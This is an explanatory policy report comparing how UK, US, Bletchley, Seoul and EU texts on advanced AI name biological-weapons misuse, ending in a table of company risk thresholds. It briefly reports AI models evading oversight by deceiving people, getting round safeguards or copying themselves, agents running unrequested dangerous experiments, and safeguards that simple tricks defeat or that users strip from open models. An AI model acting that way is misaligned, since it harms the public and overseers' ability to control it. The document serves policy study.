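# How government and intergovernmental AI risk lists name biological misuse

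## The five documents and the ways a risk list can name biology

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make, obtain or release a biological weapon. At least five official texts or sets of texts on advanced AI mentioned this danger between October 2023 and July 2025: a UK government discussion paper, US Executive Order 14110, the Bletchley Declaration, the texts agreed at a summit in Seoul, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

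All five documents address biology, but with different levels of specificity. UK officials gave it an entry headed "Dual Use Science risks", which mentions biological or chemical weapons. The governments at Bletchley named biotechnology alongside cybersecurity. The US order names biology alone in some provisions and as one of four kinds of weapon in another. The Seoul texts range from an explicit mention of chemical or biological weapons to no mention of any weapon. The EU Code puts biology in a single entry with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

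### Who issued the documents, and what force they have

Three of the documents appeared within about a week. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) gives its publication date as 25 October 2023, but the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, gives Thursday 26 October, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was due to speak on AI risks. Two further reports came out with the paper. One drew on intelligence assessments and looked ahead to 2025, and the other, by the Government Office for Science, set out scenarios for 2030. All of this was briefing material for a summit the following week, and none of it is binding. The government states that the paper "does not represent government policy", and adds in the full text that the outside experts who commented on the draft do not necessarily share its views. The paper is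 therefore good evidence of what British officials thought worth discussing, but not of what their government had decided to do.

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, and the Federal Register, the official journal of the US government, published it on 1 November. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal departments and agencies. It has legal force, but it affects companies only through what those agencies then require of them, and a President can revoke it at any time. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

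The third text of that week is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the agreement to the first day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024. The Declaration is a statement of shared concern and intent. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and to support research, but they accept no enforceable duties and place none on companies.

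"The Seoul texts" is a loose name for the papers from the next summit, in May 2024. The Australian government has published three of them together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration, with an annexed statement of intent on the science of AI safety. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. China is on neither list. Sixteen firms, including the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, accepted a fourth paper on 21 May, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others followed, and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists NVIDIA, 01.AI and Minimax among the firms that have agreed. None of the Seoul papers is legally binding.

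The EU Code of Practice is the latest of the five documents and the hardest to classify. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, published on 10 July 2025, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it meets the same obligations, and adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than a thousand stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The same notice gives 2 August 2025 as the date the Act's rules on general-purpose models would begin to apply, with enforcement starting one year after that date for new models and two years after it for existing ones.

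The Code covers biology in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the few companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In EU law, this means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, one of the original sixteen at Seoul, is not on the list.

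### Terms that recur in the documents

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and governments use the abbreviation for weapons and materials that can cause mass harm. The term is broader than biological misuse because three of its four categories are not biological. It can also cover accidents, not just attacks, as it does in the EU Code, whereas misuse is always deliberate.

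Dual-use describes knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives an example from the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic, when researchers used AI models trained on protein sequences to predict which viral variants would spread well or escape immunity. That work sped up vaccine development, but the same kind of prediction could help someone who wanted a more dangerous virus. The UK paper applies the term to science, while the US order applies it to models. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

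Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system compared with the tools they already had, such as web search. Suppose that 5 novices in 100 can complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 8 in 100 can complete it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is three percentage points. Although a model that answers nine out of ten expert questions correctly may look far more alarming, its score does not give an uplift figure until someone has measured what people can do without the model. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that studies did not yet control for this. Even a measured uplift on a task does not give a risk estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a method for estimating the likelihood of an attack from capability tests.

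The kind of AI system also matters. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT or Claude, works mainly with text and can explain a method, plan an experiment or suggest why one has failed. A biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that helps design proteins or other biological agents. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates the two because they pose different risks. Language models may mainly lower the barriers for people without expertise, while combining the two could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst outcome a capable attacker could cause, and put it within reach of more people.

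That division has since become less clear. Design tools usually require skill in both biology and computing, because the user has to pick the right tool, prepare the input, write scripts and interpret the output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, describes how AI agents (language models that can plan and use other software) may take over much of this work. The number of tools has also grown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Many of them have nothing to do with weapons, so the total doesn't measure the size of the threat.

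The distinction matters here because most of the five documents cover general-purpose models, so a design tool can fall outside a list that names biology. The UK government defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It expressly left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although it did discuss design tools as something a language model can operate. The companies' commitments at Seoul and the EU chapter are also limited to general-purpose systems. The governments at Bletchley, however, included "relevant specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities.

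### Four levels of naming

A risk list can name biological misuse more or less precisely. Four levels of precision, illustrated with invented examples, are enough to compare the documents.

| Level | Treatment of biology | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | It has its own entry or rule | "Developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons." |
| Paired | It stands beside one other field | "We are concerned about misuse in biology and in cybersecurity." |
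| Grouped | It is one item in CBRN | "Providers shall assess CBRN risks." |
| General | Only a broad phrase covers it | "Companies will publish limits for severe risks." |

Some texts do not fit these levels. Section 2(a) of the US order, a statement of principles, lists "biotechnology" with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which is neither a pair nor CBRN. The levels also do not distinguish "biotechnology", an industry and a science that is mostly harmless, from "biological weapons", which are a harm. Either term can appear in a pair, but "biological weapons" is more informative.

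One document can use several levels. The US order moves from that list of fields to a definition in section 3(k) that spells out CBRN weapons, and later to instructions that concern biology alone. Issuers also change their wording between publications. Before Bletchley, a UK government press release said the summit would deal with non-state actors (people or groups who do not act for a government) using AI to design bioweapons, but the summit's Declaration names biology only as "biotechnology". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a 2025 European Commission press release that refers to lower barriers to "chemical or biological weapons", while the Code itself uses CBRN. Readers who rely on press coverage may therefore think a document contains wording that it does not.

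Where a mention appears in the text matters as much as its level. A heading mainly helps readers find a subject. Someone who searched the UK paper's headings for "biological" would miss the relevant entry, even though the entry's first paragraph explicitly mentions biological weapons.

An example can be weak or strong, depending on how the drafters introduce it. The Bletchley governments were concerned about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and "such as" commits them to nothing specific about either. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more precise. Its glossary defines "including" as introducing a list that is not exhaustive but is the minimum required, so a company cannot set aside a listed item as a mere illustration.

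Naming a risk carries the most weight when it creates a duty. An appendix to the EU Code lists CBRN as one of four "specified" risks, and one of the Code's measures obliges signatories to identify all four. They must then develop scenarios, analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it is not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring providers to always assess these four, whatever else they find. The Code also mentions biosecurity in a recital, the introductory part of a legal text, as an example of a risk that companies might reduce without losing useful medical capabilities. That recital comes closer to naming biology separately than the appendix does, but companies have to act on the appendix.

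The documents with the most precise wording do not necessarily make the firmest promises. The Seoul company commitments, reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), refer to "severe risks" and name no weapon. Yet the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they have set in advance. The ministers who met a day later named chemical and biological weapons, but undertook to work with companies and researchers on identifying such thresholds.

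## Biology as "dual use science" in the UK discussion paper

The UK discussion paper of October 2023 sorts the risks of frontier AI into three groups: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Biology falls under misuse. The UK government introduced that group by warning that frontier AI may help bad actors with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and the design of biological or chemical weapons. The group's three entries are "Dual Use Science risks", cyber and disinformation, in that order.

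Officials listed biology first among the misuse risks but gave no reason for the order, so its position does not amount to a ranking. They wrote that they had chosen only a few important misuse risks and did not mean to play down the rest. The cyber entry is longer, with 28 footnotes to biology's 16, and its wording is firmer. Officials thought it likely that frontier AI would "significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks", but on biology they wrote only that there was a risk of malicious use.

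The entry's title describes a kind of work rather than a weapon, and it covers chemistry as well as biology. When the entry discusses harm, it usually pairs the two, as in biological or chemical weapons, materials and supply chains. It does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, so it counts as a pair on the four-level scale. Biology appears alone mainly in references to a science or a tool, such as "life sciences" or "biological agents", but also in a remark that experts disagree about the risk AI poses for biosecurity. A drawback of the pairing is that a single judgement has to cover both fields, and the entry does not discuss the fact that some pathogens can spread from person to person while chemical agents cannot multiply.

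### From laboratory advice to laboratory robots

The entry begins with the benefits of frontier AI, which could help train new scientists and speed up laboratory work. The UK government expected "tremendous beneficial applications". The entry then mentions weapons and immediately adds that experts disagree about how much AI will add to biosecurity risk.

Under "current capabilities", the discussion paper describes abilities ranging from giving advice to carrying out physical work. Models can offer scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions suited to the user, and may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials. They have some ability to design experiments and work out why one has failed, which improves when they can use web search or specialised software. A model connected to laboratory robots, or to a "cloud lab" (an automated laboratory that customers control remotely),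 can send experiment instructions directly to the machines.

The evidence for the later stages comes mostly from chemistry. Officials cited ChemCrow, a system that equips a language model with chemistry tools, for the claim about specialised software. They cited a 2023 paper by Boiko and colleagues for the claim about robots, and the discussion paper uses the same work earlier as an example of AI agents that support the synthesis of chemicals. The same approach could plausibly work in biology, but living material brings its own difficulties, and the entry contains no example of a language model running a biology experiment.

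Officials thought future models would probably know more, reason better and form more complex plans. Some people also expected laboratory instructions to become easier to follow once models could produce images and video. This makes sense for techniques that are hard to learn from text alone.

That passage ends with its most important caveat, that no studies had compared frontier AI with web search. Officials put this under future capabilities, but it applies equally to present ones. The entry therefore describes what a model could do without measuring uplift. Researchers ran controlled trials only later.

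The UK government judged that current AI systems had a limited effect on biological and chemical security. It saw more danger where supply chains for biological and chemical materials were already weak. It noted that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained, but that near-future advances in AI and laboratory automation could lower some of them. It did not say how near that future was, who might carry out an attack, or how many people an attack might harm. The cyber entry is much more concrete about impact. It lists energy, transport, healthcare and finance as targets and describes harms to the public, from stolen data to physical injury. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide such examples, while the biology entry cites no attack that used AI.

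Warnings earlier in the paper also bear on the biology entry. The paper says that users often discover abilities that tests before release missed, and that better prompts, tools or training data can improve a model cheaply. It also warns that safeguards against harmful requests often fail against simple tricks. Once a company has released a model openly, others can remove its safety features at low cost and use it privately, probably without anyone noticing. These points make the word "limited" less reassuring. The biology entry mentions safeguards only once, in connection with biological design tools.

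### Design tools outside the paper's scope

The discussion paper's scope excludes narrow AI such as AlphaFold, but its biology entry names AlphaFold2 and RFDiffusion, a model that designs new proteins. Officials acknowledged the departure, writing that they focused on frontier AI but that its capabilities could combine with those of narrower tools.

That explanation covers only part of the discussion paper. The paper describes how a language model can give instructions to a specialised system and so open it to more users, again citing ChemCrow. But it also describes risks from narrow AI alone. It says that, without a language model, design tools can generate new proteins with single, simple functions and support the engineering of biological agents with several desired properties at once.

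The summit had a wider scope than the paper written to inform it. A diagram in the paper's introduction places "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" within the summit's remit and gives AI models for bioengineering as the example. Delegates could thus expect to discuss biological design tools, but the paper covers them in one paragraph. That paragraph does not distinguish tools that could help an attacker from the many that could not. It also omits Sandbrink's distinction between lower barriers and a higher ceiling of harm, even though officials cited Sandbrink's paper when they defined design tools.

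This shows the difficulty of defining a subject by type of model, because a person who wants a biological weapon may use a general model, a narrow one or both.

### One unpublished report behind six footnotes

The entry has sixteen footnotes, but its evidence is narrower than it first appears because six of them (193, 194, 196, 203, 207 and 208) cite the same report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. It is by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The UK government listed the report as "forthcoming", so the public could not yet check its contents.

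In five of the six footnotes, NTI's report is the only source. Those five support claims on both sides of the argument:

- experts disagree about the size of the risk;
- models can supply tailored knowledge and laboratory instructions;
- models can help to design and troubleshoot experiments;
- future systems may make instructions more accessible and science more automated;
- significant barriers remain for new laboratory work.

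The sixth concerns design tools, and there officials also cited two published papers.

None of this makes the claims wrong. NTI is a reasonable source on biosecurity, and the discussion paper also cites forthcoming work on other subjects, including the security of AI models against theft. An expert panel commented on the draft, although its eight members work mainly on AI, security and system safety, not biology. But the entry relies heavily on one source. It cites no other evidence on the laboratory barriers, for instance, so it would repeat any mistake NTI's report made about them. This most weakens the claim that experts disagree, because the reader isn't told who disagrees or by how much.

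### "Weapon instruction" in Annex B

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* gives biology much less prominence. It draws on research, intelligence assessments and expert views, and covers non-military uses of generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images or other content. Neither its summary nor its overview of digital, political and physical risks mentions biology. The physical risks in the overview have little to do with weapons and arise mainly when organisations build AI into infrastructure without adequate controls.

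Biological weapons first appear in the last of six "most significant risks" that could emerge by 2025, after cyber-attacks, new digital vulnerabilities, loss of trust in information, political influence, and insecure use. Officials called the sixth risk "weapon instruction", meaning the use of generative AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks by violent non-state actors, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The annex gives no reason for omitting nuclear weapons, the other part of CBRN, but a probable one is that a chatbot cannot supply the nuclear material they require.

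The list is unnumbered, and officials did not describe it as a ranking. They did rate digital risks as the most likely and most serious up to 2025, with political and societal risks becoming as significant over that period, but they gave no such rating to weapon instruction.

Annex B also includes a scale that ties words to probabilities, which the main paper lacks. "Almost certain" means 95–100%, "likely" 55–75%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, and "remote chance" 0–5%. The weapon instruction entry uses none of these terms. It states that AI "can be used" to gather the knowledge and that developers' safeguards vary in effectiveness. Would-be attackers would still need components, manufacturing equipment, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task and rarely write down. Officials added that these barriers had been falling and that generative AI "could accelerate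 this trend".

Elsewhere in the annex, the UK government judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to hinder the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. This is compatible with the main paper's treatment of supply chains as a source of danger if an attacker's need for materials is a barrier only where suppliers check their customers. An AI model might then add little for an attacker who cannot buy the materials its instructions call for, but considerably more for one who has found a careless seller. Neither text explains this or mentions screening orders for custom DNA, which would be the obvious example in biology.

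The annex also covers only the period to 2025, and part of the biological risk falls later. Officials saw a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up biotechnology and several other technologies by 2025, but they thought any resulting increase in risk would probably be felt only after that year. A danger that grows later would be expected to rank low on the annex's list.

### Bioweapons in one scenario for 2030

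The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It sets out five scenarios for 2030, and biological weapons appear in one of them, "Unpredictable advanced AI". In this scenario, open-source developers combine AI systems into capable autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services worsen, and in 2030 intelligence services begin to learn of terrorist groups "trying to develop bioweapons using these tools".

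This is the only place in the three documents where biological weapons appear without chemical ones and with a specific attacker. The sentence describes attempts by these groups, but no release. GO-Science also stressed that its scenarios are not predictions. It left out new government measures and avoided benign futures because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. The absence of bioweapons from the other four scenarios means little, because each narrative covers only its most notable issues, and GO-Science explained that the same events may occur in other scenarios to a lesser extent.

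Bioweapons appear only where very capable AI is also widely available, which suggests that GO-Science associated the threat with that combination. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), a fuller account that the government added as Annex C in April 2025, scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on several factors. "Unpredictable advanced AI" has the top score for both capability and access, and the bottom score for safety. "Advanced AI on a knife's edge" scores just as high on capability but only 1 on access, because a large company controls the system. The "Wild West" scenario has open access but only moderate capability, and its narrative focuses on fraud, scams and espionage. The scores describe imagined futures and were produced quickly for the summit, so they show how GO-Science reasoned but are not evidence about real attackers.

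Annex A's discussion of risk, in paragraphs 77 to 96, does not name biology. The nearest phrases are "reducing barriers to access harmful information" and "providing new capabilities to a malicious actor", which are general enough to cover biological misuse and instructions for fraud equally. The passage on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, describes three routes to disaster: an AI system that pursues harmful goals, too many key systems depending on a single company's technology, and excessive reliance on AI. None of these covers a terrorist using an engineered virus. The executive summary lists "misused" AI among the possible sources of an existential threat, but the corresponding sentence in paragraph 86 mentions only AI that is misaligned or inadequately controlled.

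### Why the three texts place biology differently

| Text | Main sources | Period covered | Wording | Where biology appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main paper | Published research and NTI's unpublished report | The present and an undated near future | "biological or chemical weapons" | First of three misuse entries |
| Annex B | Research, intelligence assessments and expert views | To 2025 | "chemical, biological and radiological weapons" | Last of six significant risks |
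| Annex A | Expert consultation and desk research | To 2030 | "bioweapons" | One sentence in one of five scenarios |

Much of the difference comes from the time horizon. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attempt is 2% in any one year (an invented figure). Over 18 months, the period that Annex B emphasises, the chance is about 3%, a "remote chance" on its scale. Over the seven years from 2023 to 2030 it is about 13%, or "highly unlikely" on the same scale. The rating moves up a category even though the yearly chance is the same. If AI steadily lowers the barriers, which all three texts treat as possible, the gap between the two probabilities grows.

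Who wrote each paper affects where it starts. Annex B defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent", and it discusses criminals and terrorists before listing its risks. An analyst who begins with such people will ask what they want and what they can obtain, and biological weapons then look difficult. The main paper begins with what models can do. Scientific ability is one of their more striking capabilities, so biology gets a prominent entry even though officials judged its current impact to be limited. GO-Science began with uncertainties about the future, such as who will have access to AI, and used biology as one illustration of what might follow.

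The documents also had different purposes. Officials wrote the main paper to make the case for more research, and the UK government stated that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". A serious but poorly understood danger suits that purpose. Annex B assessed what might happen soon, which favours harms that criminals already cause. GO-Science wanted material for testing policy, and an unlikely event can be useful for that because existing plans might not cover it.

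These differences are consistent with believing that AI-assisted biological attacks were unlikely before 2025, that they could become more likely by 2030, and that the subject needed research in 2023. Quoting only one placement is misleading, however. The UK government listed biology first in one place and last in another, in documents published together, and neither position shows how large officials thought the risk was.

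### How the AI Security Institute names the risk

The discussion paper was a briefing, so the remit of a working public body is a better guide to what the government did next. The original aims of Britain's AI Safety Institute included tackling the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, according to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*.

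On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its first example is the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, although the release ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The renaming made biology more prominent in the government's public description of the institute but did not obviously change the institute's work on it.

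Ministers kept to this wording. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) again put chemical and biological weapons first. A written statement to Parliament that day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), added that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

In their research agenda, AISI's researchers use another name, "Dual-use Science", which they list second, after cyber misuse. They define it as the risks from AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks, together with the associated misuse, and note that such ability also has beneficial applications. The definition therefore keeps the title and balance of the 2023 paper, and it does not mention biology or weapons. The trade association techUK (2025) similarly wrote that the institute was examining "dual-use scientific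 tasks with harmful applications". On its website, however, AISI refers plainly to "cyber, chemical, biological misuse" when it describes its tests of AI models.

The choice of term may depend on the audience. A minister who has to justify public spending has good reason to name the weapon that people fear. Researchers who test models need a term for the ability they are testing, and the ability to plan an experiment is the same whether the person asking wants a vaccine or a weapon. But someone who reads only the heading "Dual-use Science" could easily miss that the institute tests for biological misuse.

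## Biology in the Bletchley and Seoul summit texts

UK officials controlled the wording of their discussion paper, but the Bletchley Declaration, a week later, needed the agreement of 28 countries and the EU. Its only reference to biology is the word "biotechnology". Ministers at the later Seoul summit explicitly named biological weapons, but the subsequent declarations from Paris and New Delhi do not mention them.

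### "Biotechnology" in the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, mentions biotechnology in its paragraph on frontier AI. The signatories name two sources of substantial risk: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that act in ways people did not want. They then write that they are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology".

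"Such risks" refers to both misuse and loss of control. The concern about biotechnology therefore covers a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help and an AI agent that runs a dangerous experiment nobody asked for while operating laboratory equipment. Only the first is biological misuse. An ordinary accident, such as a technician breaking a flask, is neither misuse nor loss of control, although it could do just as much damage.

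The governments also named biotechnology without explaining what might go wrong in it. The next sentence refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but from the most capable AI models in general. Someone who read only the Declaration could not tell whether the signatories feared an engineered epidemic, a damaged food crop or the theft of genetic data.

The UK officials' paper paired biology with chemistry throughout, whereas the Declaration pairs it with cybersecurity and has no phrase that specifically covers chemical weapons. The Declaration is therefore not simply a shorter version of the British list. Both pairings are reasonable, because biology and chemistry belong together in a discussion of weapons, and biology and cybersecurity are both fields in which an AI model's technical skill could be used to cause harm.

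The Declaration covers "relevant" narrow AI with harmful capabilities, but only if those capabilities match or exceed the ones in today's most advanced models. A biological design tool could meet that condition if the comparison is limited to its speciality, because it designs proteins better than a chatbot does, but not if the comparison covers everything a general model can do. The Declaration does not specify which comparison applies or who decides whether a narrow system is "relevant".

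The Declaration names biotechnology but contains no commitments specific to it. Its closing agenda commits the signatories to identifying risks of shared concern, building a common scientific understanding of them and developing risk-based policies. The governments also suggested that countries might adopt "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", which leaves each country free to list biology in its own way or omit it.

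The UK Government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), is worded more firmly than the Declaration. It says the signatories agreed that "cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks" caused particular concern. The Declaration gives cybersecurity and biotechnology as examples of fields, and disinformation as an example of a risk that AI may amplify, whereas the press release lists all three as risks. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the Declaration's looser sentence in its coverage.

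### Plainer language in the roundtable summary

Delegates spoke more directly in discussion. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, chaired the one on misuse, which covered risks to "biosecurity and cybersecurity". The summary's first point is that GPT-4 and similar models make it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks". Its examples are cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons.

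The summary predicts that these risks will grow as models become more capable and easier for bad actors to obtain. Companies had begun to add safeguards, but the participants also wanted governments to act, especially on testing.

This claim is stronger in one respect than the UK discussion paper's. "Slightly easier" describes uplift that already exists, whereas UK officials had acknowledged a week earlier that no study had compared frontier AI with web search. The summary cites no evidence and doesn't explain how anyone measured the difference, so it is a useful record of what the discussion produced but a poor source for the size of the effect.

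The summary could be blunter because no government had to sign it. The UK Government published it "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document", after discussing the points with each chair. It attributes no views to particular countries, so a delegate could accept that a chatbot might help someone design a biological weapon without committing their government to that view.

### What the United States and China could both sign

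China's signature may help explain the mild wording. A declaration that both the United States and China endorse has to avoid anything either would read as an accusation, and biological weapons are a sensitive subject between them. For several years, the US State Department had raised concerns in its annual arms control reports about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The word "biotechnology" avoids that dispute because it refers to an industry in which both countries want to lead.

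Yet the two governments could probably have signed something more specific. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a sentence about keeping such weapons from terrorists would not have required either to accept anything new, and it could have left out state programmes.

The roundtables do not settle the matter. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable advances in AI. Its summary warns that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, and lists misuse of such models as a particular concern. The summary does not mention weapons, but they were not the roundtable's subject, and Zeng chaired it as a scientist, not as a representative of the Chinese government.

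China was also only one of 28 countries that had to agree on the text within a short time. Drafters in that position tend to choose words that delegates can accept without consulting their governments, and "biotechnology" is such a word. The Declaration contains no explanation of the choice, so China's influence on it remains a plausible guess.

### The leaders and the companies at Seoul

The Seoul Declaration, which leaders agreed in May 2024, does not name biology, chemistry or any weapon. The copy published by the Australian government refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" and deals mostly with cooperation, innovation and fair access. The annexed statement of intent covers the science of AI safety, including shared tests, data and information about models' capabilities, and does not name any field of risk either.

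Biology enters the leaders' text only indirectly, through a reference to another document. The leaders promised to keep supporting the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, voluntary guidelines for AI developers that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. That code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those that developers should examine, and mentions lower barriers for non-state actors.

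The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments do not name biology or any other field of risk. The text that AGORA reproduces mentions cybersecurity only as something companies should invest in to protect their unreleased models from theft. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

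The commitments set rules for how companies define a threshold but let them choose which dangers it covers. Companies may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. They must explain how they chose it, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

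One clause weakly supports including biology. It says thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" to which the company's home government is a party. For a company based in the United States, Britain or China, those agreements include the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans states from developing and acquiring biological weapons, which supports having a threshold for biology. But it has no rule on how much help a chatbot may give a user, so it doesn't show where to set that threshold.

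Tech Monitor reported at the time that the thresholds had no common, precise definition and that each firm would define "severe risks" for its own models. The companies came from countries including China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France, so they might have found it hard to agree on a detailed common list. However, Yi Zeng argued in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that thresholds need to be "interoperable", so that different companies' safety measures work together.

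### The ministers' wording on chemical and biological weapons

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further than their leaders. In paragraph 1.3 of their statement, they recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with "the development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or with the means of delivering such weapons. They did not explain how much help counts as meaningful.

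This is the clearest description of biological misuse in any of the summit texts. It identifies the weapon, the people who might want it and the stages at which a model might help them. A model that could help someone buy a dangerous agent, but not explain how to make one, could qualify. The description does not cover state weapons programmes, although governments have the money and scientists to benefit from a capable model.

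Much of the vocabulary comes from existing law. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids states to support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, manufacture or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The ministers cited the resolution in their next sentence, alongside the two weapons conventions, but left out nuclear weapons without giving a reason. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with these instruments "in accordance with each state's obligations". The qualification mattered because the signatories had different obligations; Israel, for example, had not joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

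The Bletchley text's concern about biotechnology covered both misuse and loss of control. The Seoul ministers' statement separates the two. Paragraph 1.3 gives chemical and biological weapons as the only example of what malicious people might do, while paragraph 1.4 covers models that evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. The statement no longer includes cyberattacks, which the Bletchley text listed alongside biotechnology, among the severe risks it names.

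The scope of paragraph 1.3 is less certain because it concerns "frontier AI models or systems", a term the ministers did not define. If they meant it as the companies did, it covers only general-purpose models and excludes specialised design tools. The Bletchley text expressly included narrow AI, so the more precise language about weapons in paragraph 1.3 may apply to fewer kinds of AI.

China did not sign. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China attended in person and took part in that day's discussions on AI safety, but does not explain why it didn't sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign this one either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The other 25 countries signed both. They accepted "biotechnology" in November and "chemical or biological weapons" six months later, so most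 of the Bletchley governments had no lasting objection to naming the weapon. China may have held the earlier wording back, but the change could also have come because governments had learned more about the subject, or because a statement about thresholds needed a concrete example.

The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risks "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The British press release said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and gave biological and chemical weapons as its first example. That describes the aim fairly, but the statement contains no threshold and does not commit any country to adopting the proposals.

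### How companies define the biological threshold

Some companies began defining thresholds before the governments met. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first published company policies to September 2023. By March 2025, twenty companies had accepted the Seoul commitments and twelve developers had published policies. The commitments therefore spread an existing practice to more firms, which could copy the biological risk category that the first companies already had.

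Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its original policy on "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model reached a certain level of capability, stricter safeguards should follow. Its example of such a capability is biological knowledge that could assist in making dangerous weapons.

The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now differ in both name and content.

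| Company and document | Category | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
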